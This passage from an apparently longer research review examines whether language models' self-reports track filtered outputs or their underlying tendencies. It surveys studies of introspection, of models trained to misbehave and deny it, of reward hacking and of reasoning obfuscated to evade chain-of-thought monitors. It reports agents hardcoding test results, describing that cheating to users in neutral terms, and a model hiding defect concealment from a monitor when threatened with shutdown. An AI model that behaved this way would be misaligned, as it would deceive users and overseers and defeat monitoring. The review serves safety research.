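The two-group test is hard to apply to a tendency because different kinds of misbehaviour, unlike unrelated dates, are not independent of each other. Training on insecure code made even the original GPT-OSS-20B give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers who retrained a model on one kind of misbehaviour and tested it for another would still need a control that had never misbehaved.

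## Does a model's account of itself follow its filtered outputs or its underlying tendency?

Suppose a model would cheat on 10% of programming tasks, but a filter blocks every attempt. If asked how often it cheats, the model could answer "about 10%", which would match its underlying tendency, or "never", which would match its released answers. "Never" would be hard to interpret, because the model could have learned it from its filtered outputs or could be repeating a description of itself as honest that it learned in training.

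No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a model trained on filtered outputs about its own tendencies and compared its answer with how often it shows them without the filter. Related experiments suggest that models can sometimes report tendencies nobody described to them, but that their general statements about themselves predict their behaviour poorly.

If the weights stay fixed, earlier filtering can't affect how a model describes itself in a new conversation. Its description can reflect the filtered outputs only if someone shows them to the model or trains it on them. The description is also an output, so a filter that blocks admissions of cheating could hide an accurate one.

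### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model knows things about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from examples of it. The researchers might ask a model to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the list to continue separately and checked the prediction.

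Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, and trained other models on the same kind and number of examples about the first models. The table shows accuracy on sets of tasks left out of training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
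|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability does not explain the advantage. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. None of these examples involved self-prediction, but the model's predictions at least partly followed the change. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

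The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off that answer's second letter. If so, its prediction should follow the underlying tendency, because a filter acts only after the network has computed its probabilities. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no filter. If a developer used filtered outputs as the correct answers in self-prediction training, the model would learn to predict those outputs instead.

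A model asked how often it cheats also needs to know a rate. Binder and colleagues trained models only on their most likely answers, but the models' predictions still reflected how likely each answer was. On the animal task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after this training, while training one model to predict another reduced the error only to 21.3.

The method failed on longer answers, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review the model would write. It also gave no advantage on sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when the user asked if it was sure, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Predicting cheating on a programming task is closer to these cases than to predicting the second letter of a word.

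Researchers disagree about what the successful predictions mean. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training or design. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model simulating itself would use information unavailable to outsiders, but argue that this need not involve any representation of its own states. Simulation would be enough for the question of vetoes. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have special access to their own behaviour, though success on one task does not readily carry over to others.

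Singh and colleagues also show that a test can easily overstate a model's self-knowledge. In two earlier studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels as well or better.

### Habits that no example names

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, asked models about habits they had picked up in fine-tuning. The training examples showed a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, but never described it. The models could often describe the habit afterwards. For example, a model trained on insecure code might say that the code it writes is insecure.

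The training set contained examples that openly showed the habit but no description of it, so such a report is not a remembered description. In accepted-only fine-tuning, the filter removes those examples, so the model would have to report a tendency that its latest training data does not show.

Later work suggests that the change in the model can be very simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to produce these reports, and that a single steering vector could reproduce the effect.

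Accurate reports may also come much later than the habit. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters with random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise of a washing machine. They trained the model only on choices, then asked it to state each preference as a number.

| Point in training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of stated preferences with choices |
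|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A model can act on a preference long before it can state it. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make choices that matched their preferences but not to report those preferences. Atkinson and colleagues found that during training, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce verbal reports may be able to use it. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate.

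Models have more difficulty reporting behaviours that depend on a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models with these behaviours, such as giving dangerous advice only when a prompt mentioned the sea. In the three cases where narrow training had led to broader misbehaviour, the models never correctly described that misbehaviour when asked general questions about themselves.

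A developer can train a LoRA adapter that makes a model more likely to report its own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one adapter on many models with known habits and then attached it to new models. Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time with it.

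Shenoy and colleagues also tested 56 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave and to deny it. With the adapter, 50 gave at least one correct description of their misbehavior. So a model can be trained to deny a habit while information about the habit remains in its weights.

An adapter can also make a model report habits it doesn't have. On two of the eight models that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested, at least 99% of the answers given with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter confidently described such a habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model, reduced these false reports from 59% to 29% across all eight. Its reports also tracked what the model had learned. When they trained a model to switch to French after a hidden trigger, correct reports stayed rare until the model had largely acquired the habit, even though the training data was the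 same throughout.

### When good examples change the report more than the behaviour

The closest available evidence on filtered training is *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured the models' harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

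| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

In the trivia models, training on good examples reduced measured harmfulness by 39% and self-rated harmfulness by 77%. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. In the largest, harmfulness fell to 0.18, almost its original level. Someone who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

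The measurements may exaggerate this gap. Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and counted only the most harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten samples, so a low self-rating could still fairly describe its typical answer. The good examples also came from prepared datasets rather than from filtering the model's own outputs.

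### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

A model could also give a plausible account of itself by describing AI assistants in general. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often each of 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) misbehaved in different situations. They used nine sets of tests, including ones for sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They then compared ways of predicting those rates, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

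| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the test questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

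Giving a model its own record helped, but an outside model made better use of the same record. If that record contained only filtered outputs, it would mislead both models. A model that said it never cheated might then have reasonably concluded this from the record without knowing anything about its own tendency.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, although it sometimes did. So the model in the opening example might well answer "never" even if it had trained on all its cheating.

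Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results look worse than Binder and colleagues' because a model can compute its answer to a single prompt while processing a question about that prompt, but no single computation contains its average behaviour across many situations. Asking "Would you cheat on this task?" may therefore be more informative than asking "How often do you cheat?"

Other studies also found gaps between models' self-reports and their behavior. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about how they usually carried out everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they did. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models described their own preferences, and other models were given the descriptions. The other models did not reliably make the same choices from ordinary self-descriptions, but they did so almost perfectly when the original model's preferences had come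 from an explicit written policy.

### Reasoning that looks cleaner than the behaviour

A developer can read a model's chain of thought instead of asking the model about itself. One way to keep that text informative is to train only against monitors that see the final output, so that the model has no direct reason to disguise its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that models trained this way can still produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour from a reader.

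They describe two mechanisms. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The output also depends on the reasoning before it. If innocent-looking reasoning more often leads to an output that passes the monitor, reinforcement learning makes that reasoning more common. For a prompt x, reasoning c and output y, the update has the direction

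A × [∇log P(c | x) + ∇log P(y | x, c)]

The monitor never reads c, but its penalty lowers the sample's advantage, A, which multiplies both terms.

Suppose a model openly plans to cheat in half of its reasoning. It cheats in 80% of those cases and in 40% of the cases where its reasoning looks innocent. If a monitor catches every cheat and subtracts one point each time, the model loses an average of 0.8 points when it reasons openly and 0.4 when its reasoning looks innocent, so training makes open plans rarer. If open plans fall from 50% to 10% of cases and nothing else changes, the cheating rate falls only from 60% to 44%. A developer who counted open plans would see an 80% drop, but cheating would have fallen by only about a quarter.

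Fine-tuning only on accepted samples could have a similar effect if the developer keeps the reasoning along with the answers. In this example, only 25% of the accepted samples would contain open plans.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each mechanism. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output prevents habits from spreading through shared weights. Applying the monitor's penalty only to the output's tokens removes the penalty from the first term of the update. In their experiments, the remedies gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training.

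Reasoning can be uninformative even when no monitor penalizes anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only for exceeding it.
- The model had to compare two equally good answers, but earned the most for favouring the one from a Gemini model.
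- The model had to write a correct program, but earned reward only if it passed some tests and failed others.

Training changed the models' outputs, but the models kept reasoning about the instructions. They learned to do what the reward favoured in at least 93% of answers on the first two tasks and 59% on the third. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these answers on average. Some answers were three times the word limit, although the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it.

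In Yan and Hewitt's remedy, a language model reads samples that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. The developer, who doesn't need to know what is wrong with the reward, then adds this description to the training prompts. Detection improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the real goal, such as writing a program with a bug, began to appear in the reasoning.

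Documents about a monitor can also affect reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model that learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. Further documents said that a monitor would read its reasoning and that it faced shutdown if the monitor detected the concealment. The model kept denying defects but made its strategy harder to read, although the documents included no examples of disguised reasoning. Additional training made it disclose more and helped a monitor catch more of the remaining deception.

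A model can still be more candid in its visible reasoning than in what it tells the user. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents cheated on programming tasks in 467 cases, and in 97% of them the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In about a third, the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The agents' explanations to users varied widely between models, and many used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value" for the code that cheated.

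### An experiment with equal outputs and different tendencies

A direct test would compare models whose filtered outputs are the same but whose unfiltered rates of cheating differ. The Countdown puzzles described earlier would suit this test because software can identify every cheat. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on different numbers of cheating examples, then train most of the copies on outputs that passed a perfect filter. This second stage would also reduce cheating, so the researchers would have to choose starting rates and stopping points that produced the unfiltered rates they wanted.

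| Model | Cheating with the filter off | Cheating in its latest training data | Report if it follows the tendency | Report if it follows the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, filtered | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Low rate, filtered | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| High rate, unfiltered | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Formerly high rate, filtered | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A model that repeats a standard description of an honest assistant would give the same answer in every row. Comparing the first two rows tests whether reports follow the tendency, and comparing the first with the third tests whether they follow the visible outputs. The last model would train on as many cheating examples as the first, but researchers would suppress the habit before the filtered stage. If it still reported a high rate, it would be describing its earlier training rather than its current tendency.

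The researchers would need about 1,000 unfiltered answers from each model to confirm its cheating rate, which should yield roughly 100 cheats at 10% and 10 at 1%. They would also need several training runs per row, since results can vary widely between runs. They would then ask every model the same questions in new conversations, with no filter on the replies. Some questions would be about the model's overall cheating rate, and others about whether it would cheat on a particular puzzle. As Blandfort and Pawar did, they would also ask about AI agents in general.

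Accepted answers can contain traces of a rejected tendency, such as reasoning that considers cheating and decides against it. An outside model should therefore try to tell the first two models apart from their filtered outputs alone. If it can't, but the models' own reports differ in the right direction, the reports must be based on something that the filtered outputs don't show. The difference between the reports matters more than the exact figures, because a flattering bias could lower both figures. Reports of 2% and 0.2% would be too low, but they would still reflect the tenfold difference.

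If both models deny cheating, the researchers could repeat the questions at later points in training, since accurate reports may develop slowly. They could also attach an adapter trained on other models and use the low-rate model to check for false confessions. Atkinson and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on the wording of the reply. They measured which parts of an adapter mattered for making choices and which for reporting preferences. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not.
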